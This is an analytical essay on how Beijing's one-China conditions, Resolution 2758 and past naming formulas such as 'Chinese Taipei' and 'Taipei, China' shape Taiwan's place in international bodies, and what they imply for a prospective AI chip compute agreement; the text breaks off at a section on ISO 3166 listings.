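# Beijing's conditions for Taiwan's participation in international regimes, and what they imply for an AI compute agreement

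## The dispute over Taiwan's status and Beijing's stated rules

Taiwan is a self-governing democracy off the southeast coast of China. Its elected leaders govern about 23 million people on the main island and several smaller ones, according to *Taiwan* (2026), a briefing by the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of the US Congress. The government in Taipei formally calls itself the Republic of China (ROC). The People's Republic of China (PRC), governed from Beijing, has never ruled Taiwan but claims it as Chinese territory. Beijing therefore objects when Taiwan joins organizations, signs treaties or attends meetings as if it were a country. But since the late 1970s it has accepted Taiwan in some international bodies, on conditions about the name Taiwan uses, the kind of body and who gave permission. An international agreement on AI chips would probably face the same conditions,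 because factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced ones.

Japan's fifty years of colonial rule over Taiwan ended in 1945, and the ROC, then the government of China, took over the island. In 1949 the Communists won the mainland in a civil war and proclaimed the PRC. The ROC government, led by Chiang Kai-shek and his Nationalist party (the Kuomintang, or KMT), retreated to Taiwan. For decades afterwards, each side claimed to be the only lawful government of all China.

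Taiwan's politics have since moved far from that claim. According to the Congressional Research Service, voters have chosen the president directly since 1996, and since 2000 the office has passed peacefully three times between the KMT and the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), which now holds it. President Lai Ching-te of the DPP maintains that the ROC and the PRC "are not subordinate to each other", a position Beijing calls separatism. The Congressional Research Service's *Taiwan* (2025) takes Lai's statement to suggest two separate countries existing side by side.

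### The one-China principle and one-China policies

Beijing calls its own position the one-China principle. *China's Position Paper on the United Nations General Assembly Resolution 2758* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, sets out the principle's three claims: there is only one China, Taiwan is an inalienable part of it, and the PRC government is the sole legal government of all of China.

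A one-China policy is another government's response to those claims, and it can accept some of them without accepting the rest. The United States is the standard example. In the 1979 communiqué that opened diplomatic relations with Beijing, Washington "recognizes" the PRC government as the sole legal government of China but only "acknowledges" the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. “One-China” Policy and Taiwan* (2025) explains that acknowledging this position does not mean endorsing it. Washington keeps official relations with Beijing and unofficial ones with Taipei.

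The American position depends on the communiqué's distinction between "recognizes" and "acknowledges", which disappears in Beijing's Chinese text. *The One-China Principle and the Taiwan Issue*, a white paper that China's State Council published in February 2000, quotes both halves of the communiqué. The English version keeps the two verbs, but the Chinese version uses *chengren*, the ordinary word for recognizing, both times. Anyone drafting a treaty in both languages would have to deal with this discrepancy.

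How many governments side with Beijing depends a good deal on what one counts. Herscovitch (2025), in *Five One-Chinas*, sorted all 193 UN member states by their official statements as of 1 January 2025:

| Position | UN member states |
| --- | --- |
| Recognize Taipei, not Beijing | 11 |
| Recognize Beijing, but do not endorse its claim to Taiwan | 40 |
| Accept that Taiwan is part of China, but do not endorse the one-China principle | 23 |
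| Endorse the one-China principle | 119 |

Beijing's foreign ministry puts the number much higher, at 183 countries that have relations with China "on the basis of the one-China principle". That figure counts every country that recognizes Beijing, including those whose governments have carefully avoided endorsing the principle. Some of Herscovitch's borderline classifications are debatable, since many governments contradict themselves, but the gap of roughly sixty countries is too large for those cases to explain.

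The 40 are a minority, but they include the United States, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, which are home to most of the companies that design AI chips, make their memory or build the machines that print them. If Beijing asked for the one-China principle in the text of a compute agreement, those governments would have to go further than they have in about half a century to agree. This is an inference from their present policies, but a fairly safe one.

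Beijing also seems to want more from other governments than it once did. Herscovitch observes that it used to accept various one-China policies and now presses for explicit endorsement of the one-China principle. The white paper of 2000 offers some slight support for this. In it, Beijing thanked other governments for pursuing "a one-China policy", and the closing appeal has "principle" in the English text where the Chinese has "policy", which suggests that Beijing did not attach much importance to the difference at the time.

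A government that accepts wording Beijing opposes can also suffer economically. In 2021 Lithuania let Taipei open a "Taiwanese Representative Office" in Vilnius, although Beijing prefers such offices to be named after Taipei. Beijing responded by putting economic pressure on Lithuania and informally sanctioning foreign companies that relied on the Lithuanian market. Relations had still not recovered more than three years later.

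### Resolution 2758

Until 1971 the ROC held China's seat at the United Nations. On 25 October that year the General Assembly voted 76 to 35, with 17 abstentions, to give the seat to the PRC. Thant (1971) sent the full text of the resolution, which does not contain the word "Taiwan", to the Security Council the next day in *Letter dated 26 October 1971 from the Secretary-General*. The Assembly restored "all its rights" to the PRC and recognized its government's representatives as "the only legitimate representatives of China to the United Nations". It also decided to expel "the representatives of Chiang Kai-shek" from the UN and all related organizations.

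In the position paper of September 2025, Beijing argues that the resolution nonetheless settled Taiwan's place in the UN. The argument runs roughly like this:

- China joined the UN in 1945 under the name Republic of China. In 1949 one government replaced another within the same state, so all of that state's rights, including sovereignty over Taiwan, passed to the PRC.
- The UN admits only the representatives of states. Taiwan is part of a state and so cannot send any.
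- The silence about Taiwan and the ROC was deliberate. To write of expelling "the government of the Republic of China" would have conceded that such a government still existed.
- The United States had a rival draft that would have seated both governments. It never came to a vote once Resolution 2758 had passed, so the Assembly had ruled out "two Chinas".

Beijing adds that UN practice since 1971, including opinions from the UN's own lawyers on what to call Taiwan, has followed its reading.

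Taipei's foreign ministry replied the next day that the Assembly had only expelled Chiang's representatives, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan refutes China's position paper on U.N. resolution 2758* (2025). The resolution does not mention Taiwan, state that Taiwan is part of China, or authorize the PRC to represent Taiwan. In Taiwan Today's *Taiwan denounces China for distorting UN Resolution 2758* (2025), the ministry also accuses Beijing of preparing a legal basis for invasion. The US State Department agrees with Taipei about the text. It holds that the resolution leaves every country free to deal with Taiwan as it chooses and does not bar Taiwan from taking a meaningful part in the UN system.

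On the wording alone, Taipei is right. Beijing's case rests on its first step, which comes from outside the resolution. Deciding who speaks for China also decided who speaks for Taiwan only if Taiwan already belonged to the state called China in 1971; otherwise, the Assembly left the matter open. The delegates didn't need to choose, because Taipei also insisted then that Taiwan was part of China and was asking to keep China's seat. According to Beijing's own summary of the debate, they treated the question as one of representation, not of admitting a new member or expelling an old one. Taipei could accept that description word for word. The Assembly did not reject the rival draft, because it never voted on it, although the vote to expel Chiang's representatives plainly left the draft without a purpose.

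By its terms, the resolution covers the UN and related organizations, so it would not cover a body that a group of governments set up on their own for a chip agreement. Beijing claims a wider effect, saying the resolution made the one-China principle "a basic norm of international relations". But Beijing hardly needs the resolution outside the UN, since it can decline to join a body if it dislikes how that body seats Taiwan.

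Neither side has changed its position since. Global Times' *Lai authorities’ distortion of UNGA Resolution 2758 exposes separatist nature* (2026) reports that Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning answered a speech by Lai on 8 September 2026 by repeating the position paper's formula and stressing that the UN has only one seat for China.

### Why an agreement on AI chips needs Taiwan

A compute agreement here means an international agreement to limit, track or verify the making, sale or use of advanced AI chips. Nobody has concluded one. The idea appeals to people who want to govern AI across borders because chips are physical objects, whereas an AI model is a file that anyone who has it can copy. Only a few factories can make the best chips, and the companies that run them know how many they made and who ordered them.

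Most of those factories are in Taiwan. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes chips designed by other companies, including Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips. Estimates of Taiwan's share of the world's leading-edge production range from about two-thirds to about nine-tenths, depending on the year and on how small a chip's features must be to qualify as leading-edge. New plants in the United States and Japan should lower that share over time, but for now an agreement that could not count chips in Taiwan would miss most of the chips it was meant to cover.

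Taipei issues the export licences for those factories, collects the customs data and could send in inspectors. Beijing can do none of this, so it could not carry out a promise it made on Taiwan's behalf. Taipei could carry out such a promise, but Beijing would not want it to sign one as a government. Any compute agreement that includes China needs a way around this problem, and Beijing's published rules are the best guide to which ways it might accept.

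### Beijing's rules by type of body

Beijing set out those rules in August 1993, in a white paper on Taiwan that CSIS, a Washington think tank, hosts in Chinese and English. The fifth chapter, on international relations, starts from the premise that sovereignty can be neither divided nor shared. Beijing concludes that it has the right and the duty to represent all of China in international organizations, and it rejects any "one country, two seats" arrangement.

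Beijing may still "consider" letting Taiwan take part in an organization's activities if the one-China principle is the premise, the organization's nature and statutes allow it, the circumstances are suitable, and the manner is "agreeable and acceptable to the Chinese Government". Beijing judges most of these conditions itself, so the rule comes close to a veto with some published criteria. The rule covers only participation in activities, which is less than membership.

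Beijing leaves Taiwan almost no room to participate in UN bodies. It argues that every agency in the UN system consists of sovereign states, so Taiwan's return is "out of the question". In 2000 Beijing added that UN members should not support Taiwan's entry "in any form" into the UN or any other organization that only states can join.

Under Beijing's rules, Taiwan is in principle also ineligible for other intergovernmental bodies. But by 1993 it already belonged to the Asian Development Bank (ADB) and Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of Pacific Rim economies. Beijing explained that it had reached an understanding with the parties concerned in each case, under which the PRC takes part as a sovereign state and Taiwan "only as a region of China". Taiwan is called "Taipei, China" in the bank and "Chinese Taipei" in APEC.

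Outsiders looking for a precedent tend to cite these two cases, as Beijing foresaw. The 1993 text calls the arrangement ad hoc (the Chinese is closer to "special") and declares that it "cannot constitute a 'model'" for other intergovernmental organizations or international gatherings. In 2000 Beijing added a third case, the world trade body, which Taiwan could enter as a separate customs territory (one that runs its own trade policy) once the PRC was in. Beijing repeated that none of these three broadly similar arrangements was a model or bound it in the next case. The practical effect, presumably intended, is that every new organization requires a new negotiation with Beijing. Someone who proposes APEC's terms for a compute agreement can point out that Beijing has tolerated them for decades, but cannot claim that Beijing has agreed to reuse them.

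**Non-governmental bodies** are the easiest for Taiwan to join. China's national organization uses the name "China", and its counterpart from Taiwan may join as "Taipei, China" or "Taiwan, China" once the relevant PRC body reaches an understanding with the organizers. The International Olympic Committee has Taiwan's athletes compete as "Chinese Taipei".

Beijing says it has no objection to non-governmental economic and cultural exchange between Taiwan and other countries, which covers buying chips from TSMC. The 1993 chapter makes one exception, for flights to Taiwan. Beijing holds that these flights involve its sovereignty over airspace and are therefore a political matter, even when a private company operates them. Under its rules, state-run airlines of countries that recognize Beijing must not fly to Taiwan, while private airlines from those countries may do so only if their governments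 first consult Beijing and obtain its consent. Beijing reported that it had given this consent for private airlines from Britain, Germany and Canada, among others. A compute agreement would make a commercial product a subject of state regulation, and Beijing might then treat chips as it treated flights. No text in this series of documents addresses that possibility.

### What changed between 1993 and 2025

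Beijing has restated its position several times since. The fullest restatement is the State Council's *The Taiwan Question and China's Reunification in the New Era* (2022). The fullest on international organizations is China Daily's *Q&A* (2025), an article from the PRC cabinet's Taiwan Affairs Office.

| | 2022 white paper | May 2025 article |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Bodies that admit only states** | Taiwan has no "ground, reason, or right" to join | Taiwan cannot be a formal member; Beijing accepted it as an observer or guest in the past |
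| **Intergovernmental bodies that admit regions** | No rule given; ADB and APEC go unmentioned | "Tailored arrangements" under the one-China principle, with APEC as the example |
| **Non-governmental bodies** | No rule given | "Pragmatic and adaptable measures", under names that tie Taiwan or Taipei to China |

For over thirty years, Beijing has kept more or less the same distinctions between types of body and the same requirement that it agree to Taiwan's participation. Neither of the later texts repeats the sentence about models, but the omission is not evidence of a concession, because a "tailored" arrangement is also one that Beijing makes for a single case.

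Beijing has come to rely much more on Resolution 2758. In the 1993 chapter, it used the events of 1971 to show that the question of China's seat in the UN system was closed, but did not base its rules for other organizations on them. By 2000 it was rebutting Taipei's argument that the resolution dealt only with China's representation. In 2022 it called the resolution "a political document encapsulating the one-China principle", and in 2025 it said the resolution had "extensive and authoritative legal force". The rules for Taiwan's participation changed little over this period, but Beijing increasingly presented them as international law rather than its own policy. That probably makes them harder to bargain over, since a government can waive its own policy more easily than something it has described as everyone's legal obligation.

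The other change is that in the 2025 article Beijing adds a condition about the political position of Taiwan's government. The 1993 conditions were mostly about form, such as the name, the statutes and the manner of taking part. Taiwan attended the World Health Assembly as an observer from 2009 to 2016, and the 2013 assembly of the UN's civil aviation agency as a guest, both times as "Chinese Taipei". Beijing then stopped agreeing to either, and it says openly that this was because the DPP government would not accept the "1992 Consensus". By Beijing's account, this was an understanding between semi-official negotiators that each side would state orally that both adhere to the one-China principle.

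The name "Chinese Taipei" was as available after 2016 as before, but the party in office in Taipei had changed. Arguably the condition was there all along, since the 1993 text already made the one-China principle a premise, but that text leaves unclear who has to profess it. An arrangement that rests on Beijing's continuing consent can therefore lapse after a Taiwanese election. This is a more serious problem for a compute agreement than the choice of name, because the agreement would need chip counts every year, not only when the KMT governs.

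The 2022 white paper also describes how treaties would apply to Taiwan after unification. With the central government's approval, "relevant international conventions can be applied" there, and international organizations may open offices. Beijing evidently believes it has the right to decide whether a treaty applies to Taiwan. In negotiations over a compute agreement, it could well offer to sign for the whole of China and extend the terms to Taiwan on its own authority. That would satisfy all three parts of the one-China principle, but it would not get inspectors into a factory under Taipei's jurisdiction.

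## Names: "Chinese Taipei", "Taipei, China" and the separate customs territory

If Taipei's own officials are to take part in an agreement, the text needs a name for them. Beijing rejects "Republic of China", which implies a second Chinese state, and "Taiwan" on its own, which suggests a separate country. A naming formula avoids both and contains no word that implies a state. Each government can give its own explanation of the formula at home without accepting the other's.

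Taipei once objected to the name "Taiwan". In 1959 the International Olympic Committee (IOC) told Taiwan's athletes to compete as "Taiwan" or "Formosa", and at the opening ceremony in Rome the next year they displayed a banner reading "under protest", as Chu recounts in *Taiwan in the Olympics* (2024). Taipei still claimed to govern all of China, and the name "Taiwan" suggested that it governed only one island. By 2018 opinion had shifted enough that Taiwan held a referendum on whether to ask to compete as "Taiwan" again.

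### What each formula concedes

| Formula | Where it appears | What Taipei gives up | What Beijing gives up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Chinese Taipei" | Olympics, APEC, World Organisation for Animal Health | Its official name and the word "Taiwan" | A clear statement that Taipei belongs to China |
| "Taipei, China" | Asian Development Bank | The same, in a form that reads like a city and its country | Very little |
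| "Taiwan, China" | Some non-governmental bodies; Beijing's 2007 proposal on animal health | Any ambiguity about whether the island is in China | Only its dislike of the word "Taiwan" |
| "Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu" | World Trade Organization (WTO) | Any suggestion of being a state | The word "China" in the main name |
| "Fishing entity" | Fisheries treaties | Any status beyond that of running a fleet | Any mention of China in the category |

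With the comma, "Taipei, China" reads like "Lyon, France", a city followed by its country. "Chinese" can refer to a culture, a language or an ancestry as well as a state, so Taipei can accept "Chinese Taipei" without saying which state it belongs to. The capital's name also suits both sides, because Beijing can treat Taipei as a local authority while Taipei can read the word the way newspapers use "Paris" for the French government. The bank prints its version as "Taipei,China", and Focus Taiwan's *Finance minister protests name Taiwan has had at ADB since 1986* notes that the missing space is deliberate. Presumably it makes the name look slightly more like a single label and less like an address.

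"Chinese Taipei" has two translations into Chinese. Beijing prefers *Zhongguo Taibei*, which is close in meaning to "Taipei, China" because *Zhongguo* is the everyday word for the country China. Taipei uses *Zhonghua Taibei*. *Zhonghua* is a broader word for the Chinese nation or civilization, and it appears in the full official names of both governments, so neither can easily object to it.

The difference became urgent in 1989, when Taipei made it legal for athletes to attend official international events in mainland China, where the signs and programmes would be in Chinese. According to the Taipei Times (2023), the head of Taiwan's national training centre, Chi Chien-hung, flew to Beijing that March to ask for talks on the translation. The two Olympic committees reached an agreement in Hong Kong in April. Beijing's side accepted *Zhonghua Taibei* for official events, although Chinese officials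 and media have often used the other version elsewhere. The British Foreign and Commonwealth Office file *Relations between Hong Kong and Taiwan* (1989) records only that the committees agreed on "Chinese Taipei". Both had already used that English name for years, so the file leaves out the actual subject of the talks, the Chinese translation.

Chinese is not an official language of the IOC, the Asian Development Bank, APEC, the WTO or the World Organisation for Animal Health. That has probably helped these names last, because none of these bodies has had to publish an authoritative Chinese version. A treaty negotiated through the UN normally has an official Chinese text, and a compute agreement with such a text would have to choose a Chinese translation of the name used for Taiwan.

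### The Olympic formula, 1979 to 1981

Beijing left the IOC in 1958 because the committee also recognized Taipei. When Beijing's sports federation applied to return in 1975, it asked the IOC to expel Taiwan's committee immediately, but the IOC wanted both as members. In 1976 Canada, the host of the Montreal Summer Games, barred Taiwan's team from using the ROC's name, flag and anthem after lobbying from Beijing. The team withdrew, and by Chu's account this persuaded the IOC's leaders that Taipei would have to give up the name "ROC".

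After Washington switched recognition to Beijing in January 1979, Beijing dropped its demand that the IOC expel Taiwan's committee. Beijing's sports federation proposed that its own committee represent all of China as the "Chinese Olympic Committee". Under this proposal, Taiwan's committee could stay as a local body, but could not use the names "ROC" or "Taiwan", the ROC's symbols or its anthem. Taipei told the IOC that Taiwan's committee could change its name if it kept equal status and rights.

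In April 1979, in Montevideo, the IOC tried the names "Chinese Olympic Committee, Taipei" and "Chinese Olympic Committee, Beijing". Beijing objected that this created two Chinas. The names differed only in the city, which implied two Chinese committees of equal standing.

The IOC's Executive Board removed the symmetry between the two committees at a meeting in Nagoya that October. Beijing's committee became the "Chinese Olympic Committee", with the PRC's flag and anthem. Taiwan's became the "Chinese Taipei Olympic Committee" and had to submit a new flag, emblem and anthem for the board's approval. The board wrote this formula on terms fairly close to Beijing's proposal, and IOC members approved it by post a month later.

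Taipei was furious, and Henry Hsu, a retired Taiwanese admiral and IOC member, sued the IOC in a Swiss court for breaching its procedures. The lawsuit troubled the IOC's president until he retired in 1980, and his successor, Juan Antonio Samaranch, offered Hsu a deal. If Hsu withdrew the suit and Taipei accepted the Nagoya terms, Samaranch would secure Taiwan's membership in the international sports federations, let Taiwan design its own flag and emblem, and ensure that another Taiwanese member followed Hsu onto the IOC. Both sides signed an agreement in Lausanne in March 1981. Canadian Sport History's *Taiwan back in Olympics* quotes its central promise, that Taiwan would take part "with the same status and the same rights" as every other national committee.

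That promise did not make Taiwan a country in Olympic law. According to the Wikipedia article *Republic of China at the Olympics*, the Olympic Charter of the time allowed "country" to mean a "geographical area, district or territory". Beijing could therefore describe Taiwan's committee as a regional branch, while Taipei could point to the committee's equal rights.

Those rights have mostly held. Taiwan has competed as "Chinese Taipei" since 1984, though the IOC strictly bans the ROC's symbols from its venues. The seat on the IOC was less secure. Wu Ching-kuo succeeded Hsu in 1988 and retired in 2020, and Chu reports that no Taiwanese member has followed. The name has been very hard to change. Before Taiwan's 2018 referendum on a new name, the IOC cited the 1981 agreement and told Taiwan in writing, for the third time, that it would not approve a change, according to the Taipei Times (2018).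 Voters then rejected the proposal.

### The Asian Development Bank, 1983 to 1986

The Asian Development Bank (ADB) lends to poorer countries in Asia and the Pacific. Taiwan helped found it in 1966 under the name Republic of China. Taipei had held the seat of all China in the UN and the World Bank, but its shares and votes in the ADB reflected Taiwan's own economy and population, as the CIA noted in a secret memo, *China and the Asian Development Bank* (1983). Taiwan had about 1.5 percent of the votes, while Japan and the United States each had 13.6 percent.

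Beijing nevertheless expected to replace Taiwan as it had in the World Bank, and in February 1983 it asked the ADB to end Taiwan's membership. The dispute was over whether Taiwan could stay, not whether Beijing could join. *China's Entry into the Asian Development Bank and Japanese Diplomacy*, a Japanese-language article from Keio University (*中国のアジア開発銀行加盟問題と日本外交、1982‒1986 年* (2026)), points out that 38 of the bank's 45 members already recognized Beijing and that even Taipei did not object to its admission.

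Taiwan had paid its debts, so the bank had no technical reason to expel it, according to *Asian Development Bank*, a British government brief from 1986. The US Congress had also passed resolutions that Washington should cut or even end its funding if the bank expelled Taiwan. Many members supported Beijing's application but did not want the bank to lose US funding over it.

Beijing's position softened over the next year. In March 1984 Foreign Minister Wu Xueqian told his Japanese counterpart, Shintaro Abe, that he had suggested to the Americans that Taiwan become an associate member under the name "China-Taiwan". Abe called the idea "a favorable solution", according to *Cable from Ambassador Katori to the Foreign Minister* (1984). Taiwan would still have lost its full membership.

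The bank settled the final terms in long talks with both sides. On 7 January 1986 its directors approved Beijing's entry and agreed that Taiwan would keep its "separate identity and membership" as "Taipei, China", according to the FCO's *Hong Kong and the Asian Development Bank* (1986). Taiwan remained a full member with a vote, but could no longer call itself the Republic of China or fly a flag at annual meetings.

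This was a better result for Taipei than informed outsiders had expected. In the 1983 memo, CIA analysts predicted that Beijing would "almost certainly" insist, at a minimum, that Taipei lose its official voting status. They were wrong, which is a reason for some caution about forecasts of Beijing's minimum terms, including those on chips.

Taipei never accepted the name "Taipei, China" at the Asian Development Bank, but it refused to leave the bank. It stayed away from meetings for two years rather than attend under that name. The delegation it sent to Manila in 1988 put an "Under protest" sign beside its nameplate and covered the name on its badges. In 1989 cabinet minister Shirley Kuo led a delegation to the bank's meeting in Beijing, the first visit by Taiwanese officials to the mainland since 1949.

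Taiwan now routinely protests the name "Taipei, China" at the Asian Development Bank. Finance Minister Chuang Tsui-yun did so at the May 2026 meeting in Uzbekistan, where she represented Taiwan on the bank's board. Taiwan's legislature has also frozen nearly a quarter of its funding for the bank over the name, according to TaiwanPlus' *Asian Development Bank Funding Frozen Over 'Taipei, China' Designation*. The bank has not changed the name in forty years, but Taiwan still has its seat.

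### The animal health resolution of 2007

The World Organisation for Animal Health, then known by its French initials, OIE, sets standards for the livestock trade and collects reports of animal disease. Taiwan joined in 1954. When the OIE admitted the PRC in 1992, Taiwan had to take the name "Taipei China", according to the Taipei Times (2009). Beijing still did not participate fully. The OIE tried to settle the problem with a resolution in 2003, but its president later said the resolution had proved impossible to carry out.

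In 2007 Beijing proposed its own resolution. Taipei published the draft, and UNPO (2007), an organization for peoples without UN representation, reproduced the preamble. David Lin, a senior Taiwanese diplomat, complained about a revised version to the American Institute in Taiwan (AIT), Washington's unofficial embassy. He argued that not even Resolution 2758 had tried to place Taiwan under PRC sovereignty, and that Beijing would use the OIE as a precedent elsewhere, according to AIT's *Taiwan dismayed over OIE resolution; sees thin edge of a wedge* (2007).

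The United States and the European Union put forward a compromise text the day before the vote. The differences from Beijing's draft are small but important:

| | Beijing's draft | Resolution adopted on 25 May 2007 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **One China** | "Recognizing" that there is one China and Taiwan is part of it | "Affirming adherence to One China policy" and "noting" China's view that it includes Taiwan |
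| **Name** | "Taiwan, China" | "Chinese Taipei" |
| **Status** | Non-sovereign member | "Non-sovereign regional member" |

The change from "recognizing" to "noting" repeats the distinction Washington drew in 1979 between recognizing and acknowledging. Scoop's *WikiLeaks cable*, a leaked American cable, says New Zealand's foreign ministry heard that both Beijing and Taipei had accepted the compromise, but could not find out who had negotiated it or whether the officials involved had the authority to agree. Taipei's acceptance was grudging at best, since its delegate called the text unacceptable before the vote and protested strongly afterwards, according to the OIE's *Final Report 2007* (2007). Of the 144 countries present, 12 voted against and 5 abstained.

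Taipei objected more to being labelled "non-sovereign" than to its new name. Taiwan Today's *OIE downgrades 'Chinese Taipei'* (2007) reports that the deputy foreign minister, Chang Siao-yue, reluctantly accepted "Chinese Taipei" but "absolutely" refused "non-sovereign". Chang said Taiwan would keep attending as a full member, since the OIE's charter had no category for non-sovereign members. The new name was arguably a slight improvement on "Taipei China", and the Taipei Times credits the United States, Japan and the EU with obtaining it. But a naming formula works by leaving Taiwan's status unstated, and the OIE's members put that status in writing. The OIE settlement therefore seems worse for Taipei than the bank's, even though the name is better.

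Other governments immediately interpreted the resolution in different ways. The American delegate welcomed both China and Chinese Taipei as "full members". Argentina's delegate supported the resolution but warned that the new status should not apply to territories whose sovereignty is disputed at the UN, presumably with the Falkland Islands in mind. A legal category created for Taiwan can therefore cause problems for countries that have no stake in Taiwan's status.

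The practical terms became clearer six months later, when Bernard Vallat, the OIE's director general, met both delegations in New Zealand. As Vallat reported to his staff in *Rapport de mission / Mission report* (2007), he and the OIE's president assured Taipei that it could:

- vote
- host reference laboratories (the specialist laboratories on which the OIE relies for particular diseases)
- send its delegate to every OIE meeting held in China.

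They also told Taipei that neither could visit it officially. A training seminar in Taiwan would have to wait for consultations with the Chinese embassy. Meanwhile, Vallat was completing an exchange of letters with Beijing on how to apply the resolution, and he advised his staff to keep the letters confidential to avoid increasing tensions. Taipei kept its formal rights but could not see all the conditions attached to them.

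Vallat also told his staff to write "Member" instead of "Member Country". In the 2007 report, this instruction comes straight after a reminder to respect the commitments to China, so it may have been meant to honour them. In 2009 a Taiwanese official presented the OIE's plan to make the same change in its charter as a friendly gesture to Taiwan, since "member" does not imply that Taiwan is non-sovereign. Both readings are plausible, and the word offended neither side.

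### Why the order of entry matters

Taiwan was already a member in all three cases when Beijing set its terms. Beijing got Taiwan's name changed each time, and had the ROC flag removed from the Games and the bank's meetings. Taiwan kept its membership and its vote, although Beijing had first demanded its expulsion from both the IOC and the bank. By 2007 Beijing no longer asked for expulsion, and it noted in its own draft that the OIE had never expelled a member.

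The likely reason is that a deadlock hurt Beijing more than Taipei. While the talks went on, Taiwan kept its seat and Beijing went without Olympic medals or development loans. But when Beijing is already a member, or both sides are applying to a new body, a deadlock leaves Taiwan outside.

Joining before Beijing has not always been enough to keep Taipei in an organization. Taipei lost its membership entirely at the UN and the World Bank, where it held China's seat. Interpol, the international police organization, removed it in 1984 (Łuszczykiewicz-Mendis and Mendis, *Taiwan and International Organizations in US-China Competition*, 2025). In the ADB, Taiwan had a seat sized for Taiwan alone and an ally prepared to withhold money, which probably mattered as much as the date it joined.

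A late entrant can also do well if the rules already contain a suitable category, as they did at the WTO. WTO rules admit separate customs territories, and Taipei chose to apply as one in 1990. It entered in 2002, 21 days after the PRC. Its WTO name lists the islands it governs, with "Chinese Taipei" only in brackets, as Börjesson and Chen's *Taiwan and International Organizations* (2024) shows. This is perhaps the best name Taipei has obtained anywhere, though it did not prevent a dispute in 2026 over how visas for a WTO meeting described Taiwan's delegates.

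Fisheries negotiators had to create a new category to include Taiwan, which has one of the world's largest high-seas fleets, because catch limits that left it out would not have protected fish stocks. A 1995 UN agreement extended its rules to "fishing entities", and the commission that manages tuna in the western and central Pacific used the term to bring Taiwan in. Taiwan accepts the commission's rules in a separate document and takes part in its decisions without becoming a party to the treaty. The same reasoning would apply easily to chips, because Taiwan also controls much of what a compute agreement would need to cover. The World Semiconductor Council, an industry body, already uses the name "Chinese Taipei".

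A compute agreement would be new, so Taiwan would have no seat to defend. Its supporters could try to create one by founding the agreement with Taiwan and inviting Beijing later. The record suggests this would help, but probably less than it did at the ADB, because Beijing wanted the bank's loans. A compute agreement would mostly offer it limits on chips, and the other members might want Beijing to join more than Beijing wanted to. In that case a deadlock would press them to make concessions, and Taiwan's name and status would be among the first changes Beijing asked for.

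## Listings: how "Taiwan, Province of China" enters lists, databases and visas

A listing is the label given to Taiwan in a list of countries, a database or a form. Taipei had some say in most of the names described so far, even where it lost the argument, but it usually has none in a listing because the compiler can pick the label without consulting it. Taipei objects most to "Taiwan, Province of China", which unambiguously describes the island as part of China, unlike "Chinese Taipei".

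People from Taiwan often come across the label "Taiwan, Province of China" when they book a flight or a hotel, or register for an academic conference. Chng (2025), an opinion piece calling for a change, observes that many of the companies that use it have no ties to Beijing and no policy on Taiwan. When customers complain, many of these companies are surprised and quickly correct the entry. They had copied a standard list, whose compilers had copied the name from the United Nations.

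### The UN's legal opinions

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs holds that all official UN documents have used the label since the General Assembly passed Resolution 2758. The German Marshall Fund's *GMF Research Reveals PRC Pressure on UN Personnel, Think Tanks* (2022) reports that Beijing has pressed UN staff to revise the wording of historical documents, which is a reason for caution about the word "all". But the UN does use the label, and Beijing quotes legal opinions from the UN's own Office of Legal Affairs to support its position. In those opinions, the lawyers wrote that the UN regards Taiwan "as a province of China with no separate status" and that the authorities in Taipei do not "enjoy any form of government status".

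The UN's lawyers have applied the resolution to more than the question of who holds China's seat. In an opinion printed in the UN's Juridical Yearbook for 1972, they cited it to explain why the Secretary-General had withdrawn press accreditation from reporters of the Central News Agency of China, Taiwan's news agency.

In a memo in the 2010 yearbook, UN lawyers advised that the UN could not accept Taiwanese passports, because since 1971 it had considered Taiwan "for all purposes" to be an integral part of the PRC. Drun and Glaser found in *The Distortion of UN Resolution 2758 to Limit Taiwan’s Access* (2022) that UN staff enforced this unevenly. By 2015 Taiwanese newspapers were reporting that guards had told some visitors to come back with PRC passports, which people from Taiwan cannot get. In June 2017 UN staff in Geneva turned a Taiwanese professor and her students away from a public gallery.

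The phrase "for all purposes" had already caused a diplomatic row in 2007, when Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon used it in rejecting Taiwan's application for UN membership. Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand and the United States objected. According to a leaked cable, Ban admitted that he "had gone too far" and confirmed that the UN would stop describing Taiwan as part of China. The legal office agreed to drop what it called "the unhelpful phrase". The promise seems to have had little effect, since the UN then published the passport memo in its yearbook with almost the same wording. Someone had removed the dates from the memo, so the lawyers may have written it before Ban backed down.

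Legally, these opinions are advice from the Secretariat's lawyers to its staff. Staff act on them, so the opinions affect who can enter UN buildings. They do not bind governments, and the lawyers have no power to decide which state a territory belongs to.

The United States has rejected them in part. In January 2020 Courtney Nemroff, then the acting US representative to the UN's Economic and Social Council, told a UN meeting that Washington did not accept that Resolution 2758 obliges the UN to consider Taiwan a province of China. But she relied on a 2010 opinion by the same lawyers, which bars the UN from altering the names in documents that member states submit. The Secretariat must therefore leave the word "Taiwan" unchanged in a government's paper. Nemroff argued that non-governmental organizations (NGOs) should have the same protection.

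Drun and Glaser also argue that the lawyers used to cite a UN "one China" policy, which nobody ever defined, and now simply repeat Beijing's position. The shift may be less clear-cut, because Ban's 2007 letter already went as far as anything the lawyers have written since. They also object that they think Beijing wants its principle to become customary international law, meaning rules that grow out of what states consistently do because they believe the law requires it. Beijing argues that the UN must hold the principle because governments accepted it when they recognized the PRC, and that governments must accept it because the UN holds it.

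In 2024, Glaser and the legal scholar Jacques deLisle argued in a report that Resolution 2758 does not establish Beijing's principle in law. The Chinese state media outlet Global Times replied in *How Glaser misinterprets UNGA Resolution 2758* (2024) that the report was part of a coordinated American campaign to distort the resolution.

If deLisle and Glaser are right about the resolution, the legal opinions have little basis. Beijing has a stronger argument from practice, since UN staff have used the label for decades and most governments have not objected. But customary law depends mainly on what states do and less on what a secretariat does. Objections like the one in 2007 also make it harder for Beijing to present silence as agreement.

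### ISO 3166 and the lists that copy it

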